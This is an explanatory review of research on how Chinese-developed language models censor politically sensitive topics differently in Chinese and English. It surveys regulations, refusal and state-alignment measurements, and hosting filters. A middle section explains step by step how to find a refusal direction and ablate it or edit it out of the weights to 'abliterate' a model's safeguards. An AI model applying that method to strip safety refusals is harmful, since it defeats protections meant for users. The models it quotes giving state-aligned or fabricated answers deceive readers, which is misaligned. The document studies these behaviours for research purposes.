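# Language-dependent censorship in Chinese-developed AI models and its removal across languages

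## What are political censorship and refusal directions in a language model?

Political censorship in a language model is the withholding or distortion of answers on subjects that a government treats as sensitive. Researchers have studied it mostly in models from China, where regulation requires developers to restrict political content. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu also release many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Other research examines how chat models refuse harmful requests, such as requests for a phishing email. In many models, a single direction in the space of internal activations drives most of these refusals, and anyone who has the parameters can remove it. Chinese-developed models often treat the same political question differently in Chinese and English, so someone who removes the censorship using prompts in one language cannot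 assume that it is gone in the other.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked GLM-Z1, a nine-billion-parameter model from Zhipu, about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing in June 1989. The model gave detailed and historically accurate answers in English, even to provocatively worded questions, but refused to answer in Chinese. Lin (2024), in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, found a different pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The model always refused to answer an English question about the detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region. When asked the same question in Chinese, it replied that the camps were a lie made up by people who wanted to hold back China's development.

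The two models gave three kinds of response between them. In a refusal, the model declines to answer or changes the subject with a stock reply. A state-aligned answer responds to the question but follows the Chinese government's position and contradicts or omits the established facts. A factual answer gives those facts. Counting only refusals would make Qwen2 seem more open about the camps in Chinese than in English.

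These outcomes are not always clearly separate. Frank had another AI model grade how state-aligned each answer was, from 1 (neutral, with established facts) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts), with refusals scored separately as 0. Two of the sixteen Chinese replies from a later Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-9B, were short scripted texts that one tally counted as answers but the grader took for refusals. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) sorts completely inaccurate answers into three patterns. Some replies disputed the question, as when a model objected that no official information described Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the essential part, such as a description of Chinese internet policy that never mentioned the blocking of websites. Both of these patterns are state-aligned answers. The third, fabrication,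 fits none of the outcomes above, because it keeps the facts from the reader without serving an official line. For example, one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

### What Chinese rules require

China's basic regulation on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu summarise the measures, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or that harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before public release. According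 to the regulator, 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing cybersecurity and data laws to violations. The regulator ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025 and afterwards reported that companies had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

In February 2024, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) added detail that the Measures lack on what engineers should test. This technical document lists more than 30 safety risks and includes guidance on questions about China's political system and history. A national standard that builds on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

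The standard lists 31 risks, the first group of which covers violations of socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image and separatism. At least 90 percent of a sample of a model's output must be free of all 31. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and it must answer everything else. For testing, developers should assemble at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not. The second set must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs.

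These clauses plausibly push developers towards state-aligned answers. A model that refuses every question about Chinese history does badly on the questions it must not refuse, and one whose answers harm the national image does badly on the content test. Giving an approved account satisfies both requirements. The clauses less readily explain a gap between languages, because the question sets must cover every language the service supports, and the standard gives Chinese and English as examples.

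It is less certain how much the rules cause the censorship that users see. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the standard, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Pan and Xu present their comparison of Chinese and foreign models as observational. They note that ChatGLM, which came out before the Measures took effect, refused far less often than the later Chinese models they tested, but its academic origins might explain this equally well.

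### Censorship in the weights and filters around them

A developer can meet such rules in post-training or in the service around the model. Post-training, the stage after a model learns general text prediction, turns it into an assistant and gives it rules about what to say. The standard recommends fine-tuning on annotated safety examples and on test questions that have produced risky output. What the model learns this way is stored in its weights, so every downloaded copy includes it. In the service, providers must screen what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. For safety assessments, the standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

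As written, the standard does not allow a provider to rely on the filter alone. It defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and that output must reach the 90 percent mark.

*Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (Yu, 2024) describes a typical filter. When a sensitive word appears in the user's message or the model's reply, the service makes the user restart the conversation. Yu put the same questions to copies of Chinese models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and to the versions on Chinese platforms. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qianwen (the Chinese name of the Qwen models) called mocking political leaders without punishment a fundamental human right. On Alibaba's own platform, ModelScope, it said the answer depended on the type of regime. DeepSeek's model took the pro-government side in both settings, which suggests that this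 position came from its training.

Yu's comparison is only suggestive, because it used few questions, Qianwen and the Baichuan model sometimes reversed their responses when Yu repeated a prompt, and a hosted model may differ from the public copy in more than its filter. Still, filtering is clearly distinct from censorship in the weights. A filter is a separate program, so ablation, the removal of a direction from a model's internals, can affect only the censorship in the weights. People who run a downloaded model do so without the filter, and people who use the hosted service cannot edit the filter or the weights. An experiment that queries a Chinese model through its company's servers may therefore measure both kinds of censorship at once.

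### How researchers compute a refusal direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + what the layer writes

This running sum is called the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, x is a list of 4,096 numbers. Because layers pass information to one another by adding to x, a property such as "this request is harmful" can correspond to a direction in that 4,096-dimensional space. The model expresses the property strongly when x extends far in that direction.

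Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, are the origin of the method described here. They showed in 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, that one direction of this kind controls refusal. Their way of finding it needs no training at all. One runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

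r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Chat models wrap the user's text in a fixed template, and researchers usually record activations at the template tokens that close the user's turn. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. These tokens are identical for every prompt, so differences in their activations come from the text before them.

Every combination of layer and position yields its own candidate for r, and the choice among them is empirical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, who carried the method over to 14 languages, compute the candidates from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language. They then remove each candidate in turn while the model processes a small validation set, and look at the first token of the reply:

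refusal score = log P(refusal tokens) − log P(all other tokens)

Refusal tokens are typical first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "I" in English. The candidate whose removal lowers the score most becomes the refusal direction, as long as removing it does not shift the model's first-token probabilities too much in general. Wang and colleagues had to collect new refusal tokens for other languages, because the English list would not measure refusal in Chinese text, for example. They looked for first tokens that are distinctive of replies to harmful prompts.

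The same method produces a political direction when given different prompts. Frank used 24 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese state (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, COVID) and 24 matched questions on non-sensitive subjects.

The existence of such a direction is no evidence that the model uses it, because any two sets of prompts have a difference of means. Frank trained simple classifiers on the activations, and they separated political from neutral questions perfectly at every layer tested. They also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology. Even with randomly shuffled labels, they fitted the training prompts without error from an early layer onward, which is unsurprising with 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. To find out whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers have to intervene on it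 and observe what changes.

### Removing and adding a direction

Write r̂ for r scaled to length 1. The product r̂ᵀx is then a single number, the amount of x that lies along the direction. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that amount:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

x' = x + αr

Arditi and colleagues add r unscaled (α = 1), while Wang and colleagues scale it by a factor between 0 and 1. A negative α subtracts r.

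Two dimensions are enough to see what the operations do. Suppose harmful prompts average (5, 5) and harmless prompts average (2, 1). Then r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and ablation gives

(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

For the harmless average, r̂ᵀx = 2, and ablation gives

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

After ablation, the two averages are at the same point, so later computation can no longer use the difference between them. The rest of each vector is unchanged. For example, a prompt at (6, 3) has a component of 6 along r̂ and moves to (2.4, −1.8). This is three times as far from the origin as the averages, because the prompt also differed from them in the dimension perpendicular to r̂. In Qwen3-8B, there would be 4,095 perpendicular dimensions.

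Unlike ablation, which removes however much of the direction a prompt contains, steering shifts every prompt by the same amount. Adding r to the harmless average gives (5, 5), the harmful average, and this is how Arditi and colleagues made models refuse innocent requests. Subtracting r moves the harmful average to (2, 1), the harmless average, but it also moves the harmless average to (−1, −3), where the component along r is −3. Ablation also changes harmless prompts, since their average component goes from 2 to 0, and this is one reason to check that the model's general behaviour has not changed.

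The word "ablation" sometimes refers to a variant of this formula. Frank multiplies the subtracted term by a strength, which ranges from 2 to 20 in one series of tests. A strength of 1 gives the formula above. At a strength of 8, the component of 7 in the example becomes −49, so the edit reverses and magnifies the component. Its results may differ from those of plain ablation.

Arditi and colleagues remove refusals by ablating the refusal direction at every layer and token position, but they induce refusals by adding the direction at only one layer. Ablation has to be repeated because later layers can write the component along that direction back. If ablation removes it only at layer 15, for example, layer 16 can still restore it using signs of a harmful request in other dimensions and at earlier tokens. Adding the direction once is enough because the residual stream carries the addition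 forward to all later layers.

The same effect is available as a permanent edit. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream (the token embeddings and the output matrices inside each layer) gets a replacement:

W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

For any input z, W'z equals Wz − r̂(r̂ᵀWz), which is the ablation formula applied to the matrix's output. If no part of the model writes along r̂, the sum of the parts' outputs has no component along r̂ either, and Arditi and colleagues prove that editing the weights is equivalent to intervening while the model runs. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can share. Such models are called "abliterated", a name that *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, the code notes to Lin's experiment with Qwen2, credits to a developer known as FailSpy. Lin was using the method on political refusals within months of its publication.

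Later work suggests that a single direction approximates refusal well but doesn't fully describe it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety-related refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Ablation left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two other findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from the one for refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing.

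The refusal direction and the political direction may be largely unrelated. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found that the cosine of the angle between them never rose above 0.06, where 1 means the directions are parallel and 0 means they are at right angles. Proving that a refusal direction works in many languages would therefore not show that a political direction does.

Language-dependent censorship raises three separate questions. The first is whether the same political question leads to a different outcome in Chinese than in English. The second is whether a direction computed from Chinese prompts points the same way as one computed from English prompts. It could, even in a model that behaves differently in the two languages, if Chinese prompts produce a larger component along it. The third is whether removing a direction computed from prompts in one language (the source language) also has an effect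 in another (the target language). If the two directions are parallel, removal is likely to affect whatever the direction controls in both languages. If it controls only refusal, the model may stop refusing in the target language but give state-aligned answers instead.

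## Do Chinese-developed models censor more in Chinese than in English?

Most tests find that Chinese-developed models give more state-aligned answers in Chinese than in English, sometimes several times as many. Results for refusals are less consistent. Some studies find more refusals in Chinese. Others find that the models refuse about as often or more often in English, and tend to give evasive or official answers to questions in Chinese.

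### Refusals in the two languages

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, for which they could not obtain that many. The Chinese models were Ernie Bot, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, all from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, all from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2025. Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese, so their comparison of languages covers three Chinese models, two of them from the first generation after ChatGPT.

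In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu report that all the models refused more in Chinese than in English, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had refusal rates of 0% in Chinese, which left almost no room for a difference. The gap between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which implies that a Chinese model asked in English usually still refused more often than an American model asked in Chinese. On 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about China's charity law or its former leaders, the difference between Chinese and American models mostly disappeared.

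Pan and Xu measured refusal narrowly, by looking for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" in replies of up to 100 characters, after machine-translating English replies into Chinese. State-aligned answers and long evasions therefore don't count as refusals. They also measured accuracy, and found that about 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. However, they compared languages only on refusals.

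The two versions of a question are not always literal translations either. Pan and Xu's published list uses "Great Chinese Famine" in English but "three years of difficulty", the milder name common in China, in Chinese. It uses "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for paid pro-government commenters, in English but "online commentators" in Chinese. The English wording is more provocative in these cases, so the difference in wording cannot explain why the models refused more in Chinese.

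Frank tested smaller open-weight models, most of them newer than the ones Pan and Xu tested. The English set has 32 questions, covering eight topics at four levels of intensity: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. Each question has a parallel about a Western subject. For example, Tiananmen is paired with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. The Chinese set has only 16 questions, one accusatory and one provocative for each topic.

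The table gives Frank's results for eight models. The third column of figures, calculated from the first, shows the highest rate at which a model could have refused the 16 accusatory and provocative questions in English. The last column shows the average grade, from 1 to 5, for state alignment in the Chinese replies that were not refusals.

| Model | Refusals in English (32 questions) | Refusals in Chinese (16 questions) | Highest possible English rate on the 16 harsher questions | State alignment in Chinese |
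|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 3.75 |
| GLM-4 | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 12.5% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

The difference between the two question sets could alone create a language gap. A model that refuses only harsh questions, meaning accusatory or provocative ones, will have twice the refusal rate on a set made up entirely of them as on a set where they make up half. Qwen3-8B refused four of the 32 English questions. If all four were harsh, its English rate on comparable questions was 4/16, or 25%, the same as its Chinese rate. If the four were spread evenly across the levels of intensity, the comparable English rate was 2/16, or 12.5%, and the gap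 remains. Frank observes that the Chinese models tend to refuse a subject however the question is worded, which suggests an even spread, but the overall rates are consistent with both possibilities. Qwen2.5-7B could even have refused harsh questions more often in English. It refused two questions in English and one in Chinese, so if both English refusals were of harsh questions, its English rate on those was 12.5%, twice its Chinese rate.

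This explanation fails for GLM-Z1, GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-7B (a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1). They refused none of the 32 English questions, including the 16 harsher ones, but each refused two or three of the Chinese questions. The cause must be the language or some other difference in wording between the sets. The counts are small and not entirely consistent. Elsewhere, Frank gives four Chinese refusals, not three, for both GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini.

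Phi-4-mini also shows that a language gap in refusals need not come from Chinese censorship. Frank attributes this model's refusals to provocative wording rather than the political subject. However, the Chinese set has no neutral questions that could confirm this, and the model did not refuse equally harsh English questions.

A much larger gap appeared when a developer known as xlr8harder gave models 50 requests for criticism of the Chinese government, including one for an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. According to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct was "quite compliant" in English but answered only about half of the requests in Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less likely to answer in Chinese. In Frank's test, Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model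 of the same generation, refused equally rarely in both languages. Model size may explain part of the difference between the Qwen results, but so may the task. A model can answer a hostile question with the official account, but when asked for a critical essay, it can do little except write the criticism or refuse.

### State-aligned answers

Frank's human raters coded 128 Chinese replies, 32 from each of four models. Half came from models with an unrelated direction removed as a control, which did not change the results. The raters found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies and accurate content in 3%. They found propaganda in 78% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's replies, accurate content in none, and factual errors in a third. GLM-4 was accurate in 88% of its replies and refused in the other 12%. Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the question. A second rater agreed with the first completely on refusals and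 well on propaganda, but only moderately on evasion.

Ranking these models by refusal rate would almost reverse their order. GLM-4 refused three times as many Chinese questions as Qwen2.5-7B, yet it was the only one of the four that usually gave the facts in Chinese. GLM-Z1 comes from the same company as GLM-4 and has the same refusal rate in each language in the table, but its Chinese answers were far closer to the official position.

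Frank has no human-coded English replies to compare with the Chinese ones, but describes six of the eight models in the table as factual in English. The other two, the Qwen3.5 models, gave state-aligned answers in both languages. Comparing only refusals would suggest that these two models don't censor, which is wrong, and that they have no language gap, which might be right.

The Qwen family moved from refusals to state-aligned answers, though refusals rose before they disappeared. On the 16 Chinese questions, Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) refused one, Qwen3-8B (April 2025) refused four, and the two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none. The average grade rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5. Since Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.33, most of its Chinese answers were already state-aligned.

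Stronger evidence for the shift comes from models that process images as well as text. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Chinese and two non-Chinese open-weight models in Simplified Chinese and English, collecting 21,708 replies. Most trials asked the model to describe a picture, such as the 1989 photograph of a man standing in front of tanks. Others named the subject in words and asked the model to introduce it. An AI judge graded refusal and state alignment separately, so that a fall in one would not be mistaken for a fall in the other.

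Across four successive generations of Qwen models, state-aligned replies made up 4.8%, 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0% of replies in the two languages combined, while refusals made up 9.0%, 5.4%, 2.0% and 4.6%. Frank also tested the newest model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its 33.0% is much lower than Frank's uniform maximum grade would suggest, but Yang and colleagues mostly used neutral requests to describe an image, while Frank's Chinese questions were all accusatory or provocative. The four generations also differ in size and architecture, so the trend may have causes other than a change in policy.

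The same study finds state-aligned replies in 16.0% of Chinese trials and 5.9% of English ones, and every model gave them more often in Chinese. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, at 3.4% compared with 4.9%. State-aligned replies usually relied on substitution, such as calling a column of tanks a "military parade" or a detention facility a vocational training centre. The mix of strategies in these replies was nearly the same in both languages.

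The AI judge missed more than half of the state-aligned replies that human experts identified in a sample, so the true shares are probably higher. The form of the request mattered even more than the language. In the condition closest to the tests of text models, where the prompt named the subject in words and included no image, 36.5% of replies were state-aligned and 25% were refusals.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in a larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in November 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, in Chinese the model's answers agreed on average with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English. The share was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528,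 the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

Of the four languages tested, only Chinese led Kimi to produce more talking points than English did. A general weakness in languages other than English would probably have produced more of them in Spanish and Arabic too. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek used a smaller set of questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with these.

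The gap may extend beyond questions about China. In 2026 CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. Significant party framing appeared in 24% of answers to English prompts and in more than twice that share of answers to prompts in other languages.

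### Language compared with country of origin

Pan and Xu found that origin mattered more than language for refusals in the models they tested, but this does not hold for state-aligned answers. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the Chinese models gave such answers in 7.1% of English trials and 18.7% of Chinese trials. The two foreign models, from France's Mistral and America's Meta, did so in 1.6% of English trials and 6.4% of Chinese trials. A foreign model asked in Chinese was thus almost as likely to give a state-aligned answer as a Chinese model asked in English.

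The rise was larger for the Chinese models in percentage points, but in relative terms it was at least as large for the foreign ones. Yang and colleagues found that the prompt's language and the model's origin had roughly independent effects. A Chinese prompt multiplied the odds of a state-aligned answer by about 3.7, whether the model was Chinese or foreign. They are less sure about the effect of origin. They estimated that the Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the foreign ones, depending on who graded the answers, but with only two foreign models the difference was not statistically reliable.

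Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found larger American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. A language gap in a Chinese model therefore does not by itself show that its developer trained it to behave differently in Chinese, because some of the gap may have the same cause as the gap in American models.

*Model Audit*, a web page that compares Chinese and English answers from newer models, excludes every prompt that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in at least one language, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.8%, often citing a policy of non-interference when the question concerned leaders of countries other than China. The exclusion makes sense for comparing the content of answers, but it leaves out cases where a model refuses a question in English and gives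 the official account in Chinese.

### Where English was as censored or more so

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of large Chinese models, suggests that one outcome often replaces another in this way. It tested Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao on 216 political requests for help with lawful and peaceful activity, such as writing a statement about a policy or organising a petition. Each request has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which differ only in the place names and the word for the government. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and recommended official channels.

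In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy, a difference of 62 percentage points. In Chinese, the difference was 42 points smaller, or about 20. It could have shrunk because the models refused fewer requests about China or because they refused more requests about other countries.

Part of the explanation is that the models deflected more often in Chinese. Deflections, which sent the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that they gave no direct help, made up 23% of the political replies in Chinese and 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections together with refusals, the difference between requests about China and requests about other countries grew in Chinese but remained smaller than in English. Their coding of the Chinese replies was preliminary and relied on AI reviewers.

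Liu and colleagues asked for assistance, while Frank and CAISI asked for information, which limits what one can infer from the high English refusal rate. A model may explain in English what happened at Tiananmen and still refuse to help organise a petition in Beijing. But the pattern also appears outside requests for help. The Chinese models that Yang and colleagues tested refused slightly more in English than in Chinese, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from which Lin tried to remove refusals, refused far less in Chinese than in English.

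The reversal was more direct on questions about Taiwan, where some Chinese-developed models failed more often in English than in Chinese. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan's political status to 17 models in English and Traditional Chinese. To pass a question, a model had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and sovereignty, avoid phrases such as "inalienable part" of China, and not evade, so refusals and state-aligned answers both counted as failures. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, Qwen 2.5 72B passed three in Chinese and two in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. MiniMax M2 passed five in Chinese and six in English. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed every question in both languages.

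Only DeepSeek Chat's gap was large enough for Ko to call it statistically significant, and this depends on the version of the test. The model passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. Ko's approximate formula gives a p-value of 0.046. The exact calculation asks how often four differences would all point the same way if each direction were equally likely:

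2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

This is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The one-question gaps for Qwen 2.5 72B and Kimi K2.5 are even weaker evidence. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suggests that developers may have tuned the English answers to influence foreign readers, but calls this speculative. The script may also be a factor. Pan and Xu used Simplified Chinese, as did Yang and colleagues, and a model may treat a question in Traditional characters as coming from a reader in Taiwan.

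The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, also reported a case in which Qwen's English answer was more guided than its Chinese one. "Guidance" of public opinion is an official Chinese policy, which the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes as shaping opinion through content as well as by blocking it. This single comparison shows that answers can be more guided in English, contrary to the usual pattern, but not how often this happens.

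Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The Chinese-developed models DeepSeek V2.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and two Russian models refused most often in Russian.

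These averages have little bearing on Chinese political censorship, since only 57 of the figures were born in China. Some of the refusals were also statements that the model had no information about the person, which are not censorship if true. When Noels and colleagues grouped the replies by the figures' birthplace, DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often to describe people born in China, such as Liu Xiaobo in DeepSeek's case. Measuring the gap between Chinese and English would require separate refusal rates for Chinese-born figures in each language.

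Noels and colleagues also checked whether a model left out praise or accusations that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often omitted such points.

Three of these tests included Qwen 2.5 72B, and each found a different pattern. The model wrote far fewer critical essays in Chinese than in English, refused to describe political figures most often in Arabic, and did about equally badly on Taiwan in Chinese and English. These results are compatible because the tests used different requests and scoring, but a single figure for how much more the model censors in Chinese would be misleading.

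### Hosted chatbots and DeepSeek-R1

Reporters Without Borders, an organisation that defends press freedom, found that three hosted Chinese chatbots gave almost the same refusals or official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused most often. The organisation's report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, covers around 30 topics and more than 100 prompts.

Hosting may explain part of this. A filter around a model can block a subject in every language, hiding a difference between languages in the model's weights. GLM-Z1, which refused only in Chinese in Frank's test, ran without a filter. Ko saw signs of filtering when Qwen3 Max returned error messages instead of answers to several questions, including whether Taiwan is a country. These errors counted as failures and contributed to the model's score of zero in both languages.

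Hosting cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found large differences between languages while counting platform blocks as refusals. Reporters Without Borders also used only three or four prompts per topic. That was enough to show that censorship exists in all four languages, but a test that small could easily miss a difference in frequency as large as the one CAISI measured for Kimi.

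Frank's results also suggest that how a model is run matters. In a separate screen, Frank sent the 32 English questions and their Western parallels to 46 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 had results for the two sets within ten percentage points of each other, including Kimi K2 and one version of DeepSeek V3. Qwen3-8B had a gap of 74 points, yet in the comparison of languages it refused only 12.5% of the English questions about China. The two tests may differ in what counted as censorship as well as in how the model was run, so the discrepancy has no single obvious cause.

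There is evidence that DeepSeek-R1 censors in both languages without relying on a filter. According to Ko's summary, Naseh and colleagues found in *R1dacted* (2025) that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to models trained on its outputs. In Ko's own test, R1 likewise failed all ten questions in both Chinese and English. The model's visible reasoning included the statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

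Censorship can persist in English and still be more frequent in Chinese, and a pass-or-fail scale cannot show a difference when a model fails every question in both languages. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which was trained on R1's outputs, refused none of Frank's English questions, and Frank describes its English answers as factual, but human raters found propaganda in most of its Chinese replies. If Frank's description is right, the small model inherited R1's censorship mainly in Chinese.

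The results for Kimi are harder to reconcile. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party talking points almost four times as much in Chinese as in English. In Ko's test, the later Kimi K2.5 did badly in both languages and worse in English by one question in ten, which is weak evidence against NIST's result. The tests also differed in model version, script, subject and scoring, any of which could explain the discrepancy. DeepSeek Chat's four-question gap is a more serious exception, and nobody has yet repeated that comparison with Simplified characters or more questions.

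## Why does the language of the question change the answer?

A model may answer differently in Chinese because it learned from different texts in that language, because its developer then trained it to respond differently (post-training), or because the service around it filters the two languages differently. Censored training text can explain why answers in Chinese favour the Chinese government, even in American models, but it doesn't explain well why a model refuses to answer or withholds facts it has learned. Post-training explains those better. Filters affect only people who use a hosted service. It is much less certain what changes inside a model when the language changes.

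### Censored training text

Models learn Chinese largely from the internet, where the Chinese government removes criticism and spreads its own account of events. They could pick up the official view from this text without any developer intending it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt looked for this effect in seven Western models: two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Meta's Llama 3.2. They left out Chinese models, whose developers may build in censorship deliberately.

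One study compared Simplified with Traditional Chinese instead of Chinese with English. A request such as "Tell me about Hong Kong" has the same words and grammar in both scripts, so translation cannot cause a difference in the answers. But many characters have different computer codes, so the model receives different input. It will have seen Simplified characters mostly in text from mainland China, and Traditional ones mostly in text from places with a freer press. The prompts covered 582 keywords known to trigger censorship on the Chinese internet, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects. As a control, the study used the same request with 491 random nouns.

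When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals, and mentioned some recent tension with Han Chinese, China's ethnic majority. When asked in Traditional Chinese, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

To measure such differences across thousands of replies, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell articles in Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. When they tested it on news, it labelled 93% of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of Chinese-language *New York Times* articles as uncensored. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and both Gemini models gave significantly more censored-looking replies in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese. Llama's replies about random nouns differed too, so for Llama the classifier may have picked up a general difference between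 the scripts. GPT-4o and the Gemini models showed no such difference on random nouns, so they are the clearest cases. The two Claude models gave almost no censored-looking replies in Simplified Chinese but a substantial share in Traditional.

Refusals do not fit the explanation. The seven models together refused 9,835 times when prompted in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in Simplified, and sexual subjects drew the most refusals. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias. That criterion seems too broad, because training on text from mainland China could hardly make a model refuse more often in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

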